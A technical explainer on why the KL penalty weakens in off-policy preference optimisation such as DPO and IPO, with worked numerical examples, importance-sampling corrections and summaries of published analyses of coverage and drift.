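# Off-policy KL regularisation in preference optimisation: why the penalty weakens and how importance sampling can correct it

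## The training objective and the three distributions behind it

Preference optimisation is a late stage in the training of language models. Human raters or a judge model compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones. Developers usually want the model to keep what it learnt earlier, so most methods add a penalty for moving away from a starting model. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

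Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model to the comparisons, has the language model write fresh responses, and trains it towards those that score highly. Direct preference training uses neither a reward model nor fresh responses, and updates the language model on the stored comparisons alone. Its best-known forms are direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO). Both approaches start from the same formula, which includes a KL penalty. Direct preference training, however, is off-policy, because the responses come from a different source than the model being trained. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses this criterion to distinguish on-policy from off-policy methods.

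"Policy", a term from reinforcement learning, here means the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x, written π(y|x). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so π(y|x) is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens. Anyone with the model's weights can compute it for a given response, but summing over all possible responses is impractical, and much of what follows depends on that difference.

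### The RLHF objective

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good example responses. The result usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref, the model that later training should stay close to. The developers then collect pairs of responses and ask raters which is better. To turn these choices into scores they need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a reward r(x, y) and makes the chance of preferring one response depend on the difference in reward:

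p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, raters are equally likely to prefer either. With a gap of 1, they prefer the higher-reward response about 73 per cent of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95 per cent. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred ("winning") response and y_l is the rejected one.

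With a reward in hand, the trained policy π_θ should maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ‖π_ref), with y drawn from π_θ,

where KL(π_θ‖π_ref) is itself an average over responses from π_θ, namely the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The number β sets the price of departing from the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which it was fitted, and without the penalty the policy can lose its variety and collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. In practice RLHF subtracts β·log(π_θ/π_ref) from the reward of each response that the policy has just written, and maximises the remainder with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

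### From the optimal policy to DPO and IPO

The objective has an exact solution. Put the penalty inside the average, so that the policy maximises the mean of r − β·log(π_θ/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the mean of log(π_θ/π_ref) − r/β. Now define

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise is then KL(π_θ‖π_r) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π_θ, and since a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, the best policy is π_r itself.

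Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards 0 and 1. The probability of the better response rises from 0.10 to 0.23 with β = 1, and to 0.86 with β = 0.25. A response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability whatever its reward, because the formula only multiplies the reference probabilities.

For a language model Z(x) is far too expensive to compute, so the formula does not by itself yield a trained model. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by reading it backwards. Solved for the reward, it becomes

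r(x, y) = β·log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

The awkward term is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is the log-ratio margin,

ρ = log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)),

that is, how much more the trained policy has raised the preferred response than the rejected one, relative to the reference. The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with βρ in place of the difference in reward: the average of −log σ(βρ) over the stored pairs. Its gradient raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with most weight on the pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. No term in it requires a response from π_θ. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as entering implicitly, through the presence of π_ref in the formula.

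IPO is derived from a different reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model used in DPO, if raters always prefer one response to another, the difference in reward is infinite, and no finite penalty can outweigh it. To avoid this problem, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, rewarded a response by its win rate, the probability that a rater prefers it to a response drawn from the distribution that produced the data. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the reward is bounded. The optimal policy has the same exponential form as before, with τ in place of β, and the margin between any two responses must equal the difference in their win rates divided by τ.

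Nobody observes win rates, only single verdicts. The loss accordingly takes each pair in both orders, aiming at a margin of 1/τ when the winner comes first and at 0 when it comes second. Averaging the squared errors (ρ − 1/τ)² and ρ² gives, up to a constant,

(ρ − 1/(2τ))².

IPO is thus a regression that pulls the margin of every stored pair towards the fixed number 1/(2τ) and penalises overshooting as much as falling short. For example, with two responses, a uniform reference and raters who always choose the first, the win rates are 3/4 and 1/4. The optimal policy then gives the preferred response a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.62 for τ = 1 and 0.99 for τ = 0.1. DPO moves this probability towards 1 on the same preferences, whatever the value of its coefficient.

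Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) observed in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that both losses average f(βρ) over stored pairs, where f is a convex function that slopes downwards at zero. The two losses differ only in their choice of f. A third method, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), has the same form if its supervised component is left out.

| Method | f(z), with z = βρ | Behaviour as the margin grows |
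|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−z)) | keeps falling towards zero |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | lowest at z = 1, then rises |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | zero from z = 1 onwards |

The IPO entry matches the formula of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues up to a constant factor if β = 2τ. Papers write this coefficient as β, τ or λ and scale it differently, so the same value can mean different penalty strengths in different papers.

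Tang and colleagues also proved that, for every loss in the family, the policy with the lowest possible loss is the optimal KL-regularised policy for the reward function that minimises the corresponding reward-model loss. In this sense, direct preference training "solves" the RLHF problem. The result concerns exact minimisers, and little follows from it about a policy halfway through training or a loss with many minimisers.

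### The reference policy, the trained policy and the data distribution

The derivation uses two distributions, π_ref and π_θ. The losses also involve a third, the data distribution μ, which produced the responses in the stored pairs. Normally, π_θ starts as a copy of π_ref and moves away from it during training. How μ relates to these two distributions depends on how the dataset was built.

In the simplest case, μ equals π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as sampling two responses to each prompt from the reference policy, having people label them, and then training on the labelled pairs. They note that in practice one would rather reuse public datasets. If the model that generated the dataset is available, they use it as π_ref. Otherwise, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use that as π_ref, which brings π_ref closer to μ but does not make the two identical.

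The responses often come from other models. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a widely used public dataset, has 63,967 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which included GPT-4, gpt-3.5-turbo, Bard, several sizes of LLaMA-based chat models and unrelated models such as Falcon and Pythia. They also added a randomly chosen principle to the instructions before each response, to make the responses more varied, and had GPT-4 score the results. This produced 255,864 responses and 340,025 pairs. Here μ is a mixture of 17 models under varying instructions, and if someone trains a model outside this pool on the pairs, their π_ref contributed nothing to μ.

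The literature does not always distinguish μ from π_ref. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give them separate symbols, and their proof that the IPO loss has a unique minimum requires both to have the same support (the set of responses with non-zero probability). Yet they define μ's samples as "generated independently by the reference policy". *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) restates IPO with responses from a fixed behaviour model μ, whereas *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the IPO reward as a win rate against π_ref. The two definitions coincide when μ = π_ref but can otherwise rank responses differently. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) remark that earlier authors disagreed on whether to treat the two distributions as the same.

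Even if μ and π_ref matched perfectly, training would still use a finite sample from μ rather than μ itself. Song and colleagues call the set of possible responses "finite but combinatorially large". The average response in UltraFeedback is 305 tokens long, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^1374 sequences of that length. A typical preference dataset holds two responses per prompt. A language model normally gives every sequence some probability, so μ and π_ref may well have the same support even though the stored pairs cover almost none of it. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, attribute the failure of the KL term in DPO and IPO to a mismatch of supports, which is easier to defend as a claim about the stored pairs.

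### Reverse and forward KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the order of its arguments determines which policy to sample from when estimating it. The penalty in the RLHF objective is the reverse KL, KL(π_θ‖π_ref), which is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over responses from the trained policy. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π_θ), is the average of log(π_ref/π_θ) over responses from the reference policy. Song and colleagues stress that estimating the reverse KL requires new samples from π_θ whenever π_θ changes, while a fixed set of samples from π_ref is enough to estimate the forward KL throughout training.

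Reverse KL also penalises new behaviour more strictly than forward KL does, while forward KL is stricter about the loss of old behaviour. Suppose the reference gives two responses, A and B, probability 0.5 each, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The reverse KL is 0.9·ln 1.8 + 0.1·ln 0.2 = 0.37, and the forward KL is 0.51. If the trained policy drops B entirely, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, but the forward KL becomes infinite. Conversely, the reverse KL is infinite if the policy puts any probability on a response the reference excludes.

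### Importance sampling and its support condition

There is a standard way to compute an average over one distribution from samples of another. Let P be the distribution wanted and Q the one that supplied the samples. The average of a function f under P is the sum of P(y)f(y). Multiplying and dividing by Q(y) leaves the sum unchanged, so

E_P[f] = E_Q[(P/Q)·f].

The ratio P(y)/Q(y) is the importance weight. It gives a sample more weight if P produces it more often than Q does, and less if P produces it less often.

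Responses A and B illustrate this. The function to average is log(π_θ/π_ref), which is 0.588 for A and −1.609 for B, and its average over π_θ is the reverse KL we want, 0.37. If the samples come from a μ that produces A and B equally often, the plain average is −0.51, which cannot be a KL divergence because those are never negative. (It is the forward KL with its sign reversed, because μ equals π_ref in this example.) The importance weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for A and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for B, and the weighted average is 0.5·1.8·0.588 + 0.5·0.2·(−1.609) = 0.37, which equals the reverse KL.

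The division by Q fails where Q is zero. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support*, state that the estimate is unbiased if Q is non-zero wherever P and f are both non-zero. *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) gives a simpler sufficient condition, that Q be positive wherever P is.

Breaking the condition can hide the policy's movement away from the reference. Suppose a third response, C, has a reference probability of 0.01, with A and B at 0.495 each. Training has moved the policy to 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.5 for C. The true reverse KL is 1.61, and all of the increase comes from C. If the data distribution gives A and B 0.5 each and never produces C, the importance weights for A and B are both 0.5, and the weighted average is −0.34 because it omits C's term of +1.96. Collecting more samples from the same distribution does not help, since none of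 them will be C.

Data that cover more than P needs do much less harm, but they still add error to individual estimates. In an example from Thomas and Brunskill, the samples are uniform between 0 and 2, the target distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, and the function equals 1 throughout that shorter range. The correct answer is 1, but the estimate is twice the share of samples that fall below 1. If seven out of ten do, the estimate is 1.4. These errors average out over many repetitions.

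In practice, a response that μ produces extremely rarely is almost the same as one it never produces. Suppose μ gives a response a probability of one in a billion and the trained policy gives it one half. The support condition holds, but a million samples for that prompt would have only about one chance in a thousand of including the response. If it did appear, its weight would be 500 million. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lectures on estimation by random sampling, writes that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also produce infinite variance.

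DPO and IPO do not apply importance weights. The objective they are derived from includes a penalty defined on the trained policy's own responses, but their losses replace it with an average over pairs written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. This replacement makes no difference at the exact optimum if every response is compared. It is less clear how much of the penalty remains when each prompt has only two stored responses and the policy can move towards any other response.

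## What a pairwise loss penalises and what it leaves free

The DPO and IPO losses depend on the trained policy only through the log-ratio margin ρ, which is a difference between two log-ratios. Jiang and colleagues inferred that multiplying the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses by the same number M leaves the loss unchanged, because each log-ratio shifts by log M and the shifts cancel in the subtraction. Training could therefore make both responses a thousand times less likely without changing the loss, as long as the ratio between their probabilities stayed the same.

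Any probability taken from these two responses must go to others, so the argument only works if some responses appear in no pair. Jiang and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote both responses in every pair, so μ and π_ref are the same distribution. If the comparisons linked every response that π_ref can produce, M would have to be 1, because the probabilities must sum to one. The argument therefore depends on the number of stored pairs being limited, which leaves the policy underdetermined whichever model wrote them.

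Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example of this in an appendix to their IPO paper. Their reference policy is uniform over three responses, but the data distribution produces only two of them. Every policy with the right probability ratio between those two minimises the IPO loss, however much probability it gives the third. Their uniqueness proof rules out such cases by requiring the reference policy and the data distribution to have the same support. Two stored responses per prompt do not meet that condition. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (2026), which applies DPO to simulated choices, likewise notes that its comparisons constrain the margins between the responses they contain and do not identify the rest.

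### An example with four responses

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A to D, with reference probabilities 0.40, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. The stored pairs compare only A and B, and A is the preferred response. Now take two trained policies:

- (0.64, 0.16, 0.15, 0.05)
- (0.08, 0.02, 0.05, 0.85)

The policy (0.64, 0.16, 0.15, 0.05) gives A 1.6 times its reference probability and B 0.4 times. For the policy that favours D, the multiples are 0.2 and 0.05. The margin is log 4, or 1.39, in both cases, so the two policies have the same DPO loss for any β and the same IPO loss for any τ. With τ = 0.36 the IPO target is also 1.39, and both policies minimise the IPO loss exactly. Yet the reverse KL is 0.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the first policy, which only moves probability from B to A, and 2.16 nats for the second, which produces D 85 per cent of the time although D was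 never compared with anything.

Among all policies with this margin, the smallest possible reverse KL is 0.15, and the largest approaches log 20, or 3.0, as the probability of D approaches 1. This upper limit is log 20 because the reference gives D a probability of 5 per cent, and it rises as that reference probability falls. The next section describes a case where the divergence is infinite.

*C2-DPO* (2025) plots the same problem with the probability of the preferred response on one axis and that of the rejected response on the other. The loss places only one constraint on these two probabilities, so the policies that minimise it lie on a straight line that runs down to where both are zero. In the example, the line is π(A) = 4π(B).

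Training may not end up at the bad end of the line. Suppose each of the four responses had its own adjustable score, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Starting from the reference, gradient descent on either loss would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount, and leave those of C and D unchanged. It would reach the margin of log 4 at probabilities of about (0.667, 0.167, 0.125, 0.042), where the reverse KL is 0.16, close to the minimum. In a language model, however, all responses share the same weights, so a step that makes B less likely also changes the probabilities of C, D and everything else the model might write. The loss does not limit these side effects, and their size has to be measured empirically.

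### The preference term and the offline penalty

The derivation of DPO and IPO began with a KL penalty, and something of it does survive in the losses. Tang and colleagues isolated it with a Taylor expansion around ρ = 0, the point where training starts. For a loss that averages f(βρ) over stored pairs,

E[f(βρ)] ≈ f(0) + f′(0)·β·E[ρ] + f″(0)·β²·E[½ρ²].

Since f slopes downwards at zero, the E[ρ] term, called the preference term, falls as the policy raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The last term grows as a margin moves away from zero in either direction. Its average, E[½ρ²], is the offline penalty, which plays the same role as the KL penalty in RLHF.

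The strength of the penalty relative to the preference term is β·|f″(0)/f′(0)|. This equals β for IPO and β/2 for DPO, so DPO starts with half as much regularisation as IPO at the same β. SLiC's hinge function is linear around zero, so it gives no second-order penalty. Tang and colleagues say their expansion does not work for it.

They also write that when ρ is zero, π_θ equals π_ref on every response μ can produce. That is true if μ covers all responses. Otherwise, a zero margin requires only that the two policies differ by a common factor, Jiang and colleagues' M, on the responses compared.

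The expansion is exact for IPO, whose loss is quadratic, but only approximate for DPO. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, found an exact split of the DPO loss into a term that depends on the preference labels and a regulariser that does not. For a single pair it amounts to the identity

log(1 + e^(−βρ)) = log 2 − βρ/2 + log cosh(βρ/2),

where cosh(z) = (e^z + e^(−z))/2. The final term is the regulariser. It has the same value whichever response won, it is zero at ρ = 0, and for small margins it is close to β²ρ²/8. Guo and colleagues write it as the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability σ(βρ), the preference probability that the policy implies.

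Guo and colleagues call the fault that Jiang and colleagues described "likelihood underdetermination", and they trace it to DPO averaging the regulariser over the labelled pairs alone. The regulariser then depends only on the gaps within those pairs, which leaves the common factor free. If it were averaged over all pairs from a μ that gives every response some probability, it would be zero only when π_θ equals π_ref. The restriction to labelled pairs is unnecessary, because the regulariser needs no labels. Guo and colleagues proved that if it runs over all responses, any optimal policy keeps every unlabelled response at the same multiple of its reference probability. In the four-response example, C and D would keep their ratio of 3 to 1, which rules out the policy that favours D.

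Summing over all responses is impossible for a language model, so Guo and colleagues' practical method, PRO, treats all the unlabelled ones as a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the combined probability of the labelled responses. In practice, a few labelled texts hold almost none of the total probability, so the hyper response's log-ratio is almost exactly zero, and comparing a labelled response with it ties that response's probability to its reference value. But PRO again leaves the split of probability between C and D free. Guo and colleagues accept this, arguing that most unlabelled responses start with extremely low probabilities and that their total cannot grow.

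### The gradient of the offline penalty

To see what the offline penalty does during training, write ℓ(y) for the log-ratio log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) and s(y) for the score, which is the gradient of log π_θ(y) with respect to the model's weights. Because π_ref is fixed, s is also the gradient of ℓ. If μ supplies the two responses of a pair independently, half the average squared difference between their log-ratios is simply the variance of ℓ under μ. Holding μ fixed and differentiating gives

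∇E_μ[½ρ²] = E_μ[(ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂))·(s(y₁) − s(y₂))] = 2·Cov_μ(ℓ, s).

Multiplying out the brackets produces two terms equal to E_μ[ℓ·s] and two equal to −E_μ[ℓ]·E_μ[s], and their sum is twice the covariance.

Suppose first that the responses are sampled from the trained policy, so that μ = π_θ. The average score is then zero because probabilities always sum to one. The covariance therefore reduces to the average of ℓ·s over responses from π_θ, which is the gradient of the reverse KL. This makes the on-policy gradient of the offline penalty twice the KL gradient, so a step that reduces the penalty also reduces the KL.

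Tang and colleagues state this result without the factor of two, which they drop when differentiating the square. In *VarGrad*, Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020) had already shown for general probability models that the gradient of half the variance of the log-ratio equals the gradient of the KL divergence, which confirms the factor. They add that the equality holds only if the sampling distribution stays fixed during differentiation. The factor makes no difference to training, since β can absorb it, but it matters when comparing the size of the penalty with that of the KL.

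With stored responses the average score is generally not zero, and the covariance removes whatever the log-ratios share. If all stored responses to a prompt have fallen by the same factor, ℓ is constant across them and the gradient vanishes, however far they have fallen. In the earlier example, under the policy (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85), A and B have both dropped to an eighth of their reference probability, so the offline penalty and its gradient are zero, while the reverse KL is 2.15. A penalty computed on the policy's own responses would detect this change, because 85 per cent of those responses would be D, each with a log-ratio of 2.83.

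Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, wrote out the covariance for data from the reference model:

2·E_ref[ℓ·s] + 2·KL(π_ref‖π_θ)·E_ref[s].

Gradient descent moves against this sum. Nguyen and colleagues observe that moving against the KL divergence term lowers the probability of both winning and losing responses, and does so more strongly the further the policy has moved. This is correct for that term alone, but when the probabilities of all the stored responses have fallen equally, the term in ℓ·s raises them just as strongly. The two terms then cancel on that sample, so the penalty neither causes the fall nor opposes it.

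### Where the penalty and the KL divergence part

The gradients of the offline penalty and the reverse KL can differ even when the data cover every response. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with four actions that had reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and rewards of 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. They fitted a policy to the KL-regularised optimum for values of β from 1 down to 0.05 and measured the angle between the two gradients. At large β, where regularisation is strong, the gradients pointed in nearly the same direction. Their agreement fell quickly as β shrank, and at the smallest values they could point in opposing directions, so that reducing the penalty would have increased the KL. This happens because the best action's probability under the optimum rises from 0.18 at β = 1 to more than 0.999 at β = 0.05, while the penalty still weights that action by its reference probability of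 0.1.

Tang and colleagues give an example in which minimising the penalty can leave the KL large. Their reference distribution is a mixture of three Gaussians on a line, centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8. The data distribution is a mixture of three narrower Gaussians with randomly chosen centres. The trained policy is the reference shifted by a distance c, which is the only trainable parameter. Both the penalty and the KL are zero at c = 0, but the penalty has several other minima between −1 and 1. Some are far from c = 0, and gradient descent could settle there while the KL stayed large. They report that such cases are easy to find and took no more than five attempts.

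A shift of 0.8 to the right shows how this can happen. Two of the policy's peaks then coincide with peaks of the reference, and the third moves to 1.6, where the reference has almost no probability. If the data clustered equally around 0 and 0.8, the log-ratios there would be about −0.29 and +0.29, and the penalty would be 0.08. The reverse KL would be about 9.6, nearly all of it from the peak at 1.6, where there are no data.

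Tang and colleagues trained language models with 700 million parameters to summarise text, using a public dataset of summaries with human preference labels. They started each run from the reference policy, held β fixed, and recorded the offline penalty and an estimate of the KL during training. Where the two quantities moved together, the KL ranged from about 0.3 to 32 and the penalty from about 0.03 to 3.2. They conclude that small changes in the penalty can bring much larger changes in the KL, and that this may make training unstable.

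For small movements and on-policy pairs, the penalty should be about twice the KL, but on the stored summaries it was only about a tenth of it. Both quantities grew about a hundredfold, so the penalty stayed roughly proportional to the KL over this range, and a larger β could in principle make up for the difference in scale.

The runs with small β are a bigger problem, because the penalty grew quickly and its relation to the KL became, in Tang and colleagues' word, "elusive". Rescaling the penalty cannot fix this. All the loss functions they tried behaved similarly, though DPO's logistic loss gave slightly larger swings in the KL than the others.

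They also measured how the drift affected quality. An 11-billion-parameter preference model served as the true judge, both relabelling the whole dataset for training and scoring the resulting policies. As the KL grew, the win rate first rose and then fell, which is the pattern of over-optimisation. For DPO, a β of about 1 gave the best results over the course of training. With β = 0.01 the policy easily reached a large KL and poor quality, and with β = 100 it stayed too close to the reference to improve much. Every loss function peaked at a similar win rate and a similar KL, but the β at the peak was around 1 for the squared loss of IPO and around 10 for most of the others.

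Tang and colleagues argue that offline training remains viable despite these results. Training always starts at π_θ = π_ref, and they argue that the penalty and the KL are highly correlated near that point. If β is large enough, the policy stays close to π_ref, so controlling the penalty also controls the KL. Their measurements support this for the runs with strong regularisation.

The correlation near the start is not general, though. It depends on whether training lowers the probabilities of the stored responses together. In the four-response example, lowering A and B from 0.40 to 0.36 each and giving the difference to D makes the policy (0.36, 0.36, 0.15, 0.13). This policy is still close to the reference, but the reverse KL is already 0.05 while the penalty is exactly zero. In the mixture of bell curves, the policy can only shift sideways, so it cannot make this kind of move.

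### Falling probabilities during training

Several groups have observed the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses falling together. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that both could decline while the margin between them improved when Pythia-410M, a small open model, was trained with DPO on Anthropic-HH, a public set of human preferences between chatbot responses. Guo and colleagues suggest that this happens because sensible responses have far higher probabilities than meaningless text after fine-tuning, so almost any disturbance to the weights is likely to lower them. Once the margin is wide, the DPO gradient is close to zero, so training doesn't bring the probabilities back up.

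A fall in the average log-probability is weaker evidence than it looks. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises an argument by Rafailov and colleagues that the average log-ratio over responses from the reference is minus a KL divergence, so it is zero when the policy matches the reference and negative once the policy differs from it. The argument applies to preferred responses only if they are typical of the reference, for example because the developers fine-tuned the reference on them. In the harmless policy (0.64, 0.16, 0.15, 0.05), the average log-ratio of A and B is −0.22, although their combined probability is still 0.80.

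The summed probability of the preferred and rejected responses is therefore a better measure. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that this sum declined steadily during DPO training, and inferred that probability moved to responses unlike those in the data. For long responses, that inference also requires a fall in the probability of the many similar responses that the model might have written instead. A single response of 305 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10^−92, so even its complete disappearance frees a negligible amount. *Rethinking DPO* considers this wider fall likely because of the way language models generalise, but the summed probability does not measure it.

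According to a theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO may move the probability to outputs that nobody preferred, particularly those that were already likely. *MaPPO* describes a related "squeezing effect", in which pushing down rejected responses lowers the probability of nearly every output except the model's most confident one. Shifting probability towards likely outputs increases the KL less than shifting it towards rare ones, though the policy may still lose most of its variety. In the four-response example, moving all the probability to C gives a reverse KL of 1.9, compared with 3.0 for D.

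Guo and colleagues tested whether restoring the regulariser helps. They trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic-HH with β = 0.1 and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the trained model's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. With DPO, the answers became much longer during training and the win rate dropped substantially. With PRO, length and win rate stayed close to their values at the first evaluation. On UltraFeedback, with the best β for each method, the pairwise version of PRO scored 29 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and DPO scored 19. The two were level on raw win rate in AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness.

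Longer answers are only indirect evidence of underdetermination, however. The researchers also trained a model with KTO, which scores responses one at a time and so should not have this problem. Its average answer length still grew from 114 to 236 tokens, and its win rate fell by 6.6 per cent.

### Overfitting to one-sided preferences

DPO also overfits to one-sided preferences, a separate weakness that people often describe in the same words, as a KL penalty that stops working. When raters always choose the same response, DPO drives the probability of the other towards zero, whatever the value of β. IPO avoids this overfitting.

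In the exact split of the DPO loss, the penalty log cosh(βρ/2) rises with the margin ρ at a rate that approaches β/2 but never reaches it. The preference term −βρ/2 falls at a constant rate of β/2, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. In IPO, the penalty is quadratic and the preference term linear, so the penalty eventually rises faster than the preference term falls, and the loss is smallest at a margin of 1/(2τ).

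How often this matters depends on what "deterministic" refers to. Jiang and colleagues say most preferences are deterministic in practice, whereas Tang and colleagues say they almost never are. They can both be right if the first claim is about labels and the second is about people. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that 80 per cent of raters would prefer. There is a 51 per cent chance that three raters would all choose it, and with one rater per pair, every recorded preference is unanimous.

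They confirmed the effect in a simulation with three responses and one comparison for each pair. Response a beat b and c, and b beat c. DPO moved all probability to a at every strength of regularisation they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when the regularisation was strong. They also explain that RLHF suffers less from one-sided labels because developers regularise the reward model. The ideal reward gap would be infinite there too, but in practice the regularised model underfits, so the rewards stay finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

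This failure concerns responses in the data, unlike the underdetermination, which concerns responses outside it. The four-response example shows the two problems separately. The table gives the loss of five policies under DPO with β = 1 and IPO with τ = 0.36.

| Policy over A, B, C, D | Margin ρ | DPO loss | IPO loss | Offline penalty | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.40, 0.15, 0.05), the reference | 0 | 0.69 | 1.92 | 0 | 0 |
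| (0.64, 0.16, 0.15, 0.05) | 1.39 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| (0.796, 0.004, 0.15, 0.05), overfitted | 5.29 | 0.005 | 15.3 | 14.0 | 0.53 |
| (0.08, 0.02, 0.05, 0.85), drifted | 1.39 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.96 | 2.16 |
| (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85), drifted | 0 | 0.69 | 1.92 | 0 | 2.15 |

The overfitted policy has nearly eliminated B. DPO gives it the lowest loss in the table and IPO gives it the highest, which is the correction Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues intended. Its offline penalty is very large, but its reverse KL is only 0.53 because B is the only response it has suppressed. The two policies that have drifted to D have about four times that reverse KL, yet one has an IPO loss of exactly zero and the other has the same loss as the reference. Changing f alters how strongly the loss penalises a wide margin between A and B, but no choice of f can make the loss depend on D.

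## Checking data coverage and measuring drift

How far a policy can drift towards responses like D depends on which responses the data contain. Theorists describe this with coverage, a bound on how many times more often a policy produces a response than the data distribution does. Song and colleagues used coverage to work out when a well-fitted DPO policy must be close to the optimum and when it can be arbitrarily bad. We have to measure a particular policy to know whether it has drifted.

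### Global and local coverage

Global coverage holds with constant C if

π(y|x)/μ(y|x) ≤ C for every policy π, every prompt x and every response y.

"Every policy" includes one that always gives the same response, so the constant C is at least one divided by the smallest probability that μ assigns to any response. Song and colleagues set μ equal to π_ref. In the four-response example, this makes the constant 20, because response D has a probability of 0.05 under π_ref. If μ produces only A and B, the constant is infinite.

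Local coverage requires the same bound, but only for policies in a "KL ball", where KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ κ. The local constant C_κ never exceeds the global one, and it is finite whenever κ is. It can still be very large, because the KL averages the log-ratio over responses, and a high ratio on one response adds little to that average. For example, a policy can give one response a probability of 0.1, 22,000 times its reference probability, and have a reverse KL of only 0.9 nats.

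### From a small reward error to an infinite KL

Suppose the reference policy splits all its probability between two responses, y₁ and y₂, and gives a third, y₃, none. The optimal policy then also gives y₃ zero probability. In DPO, the quantity β·log(π_θ/π_ref), plus a constant for the prompt, acts as a reward model. Song and colleagues assume this implicit reward is accurate on the reference policy's responses, with a mean squared error of at most ε. This assumption favours DPO, because the DPO loss does not change if the implicit reward is wrong by the same amount on every response.

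The assumption allows the implicit reward to be too low by √ε on both y₁ and y₂. In that case, each response has e^(−√ε/β) times its optimal probability, and y₃ gets the remaining 1 − e^(−√ε/β). With √ε = 0.01, y₃ gets 9.5 per cent of the probability when β = 0.1 and 63 per cent when β = 0.01. Because π_ref(y₃) is zero, the reverse KL is infinite in both cases. The theorem shows that such a policy satisfies the assumption, but not that gradient descent would find it.

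Even a policy that minimises the IPO loss exactly can have infinite reverse KL. If raters prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p and the reference gives each a probability of ½, minimising the loss fixes log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) at (p − ½)/β. (Song and colleagues give p/β, which leaves out the average over both orders of the pair, but this does not affect their conclusion.) As in the example from the IPO paper, the loss does not constrain the combined probability of y₁ and y₂. If the policy gives any probability to y₃, the reverse KL is again infinite, because the reference gives y₃ none.

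Under global coverage, an accurate implicit reward is enough to keep the KL-regularised objective within a constant times C·√ε of its maximum. The proof compares a response from the optimal policy with one from the DPO policy. The squared error on such pairs is at most C² times the squared error on pairs from the reference, and taking the square root gives C·√ε.

RLHF needs only local coverage, provided that the learned reward r̂ always lies between −R′ and R′. Its optimal policy is π_ref·exp(r̂/β)/Z, and therefore

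KL(π_RLHF‖π_ref) = E_RLHF[r̂]/β − log Z ≤ (E_RLHF[r̂] − E_ref[r̂])/β ≤ 2R′/β.

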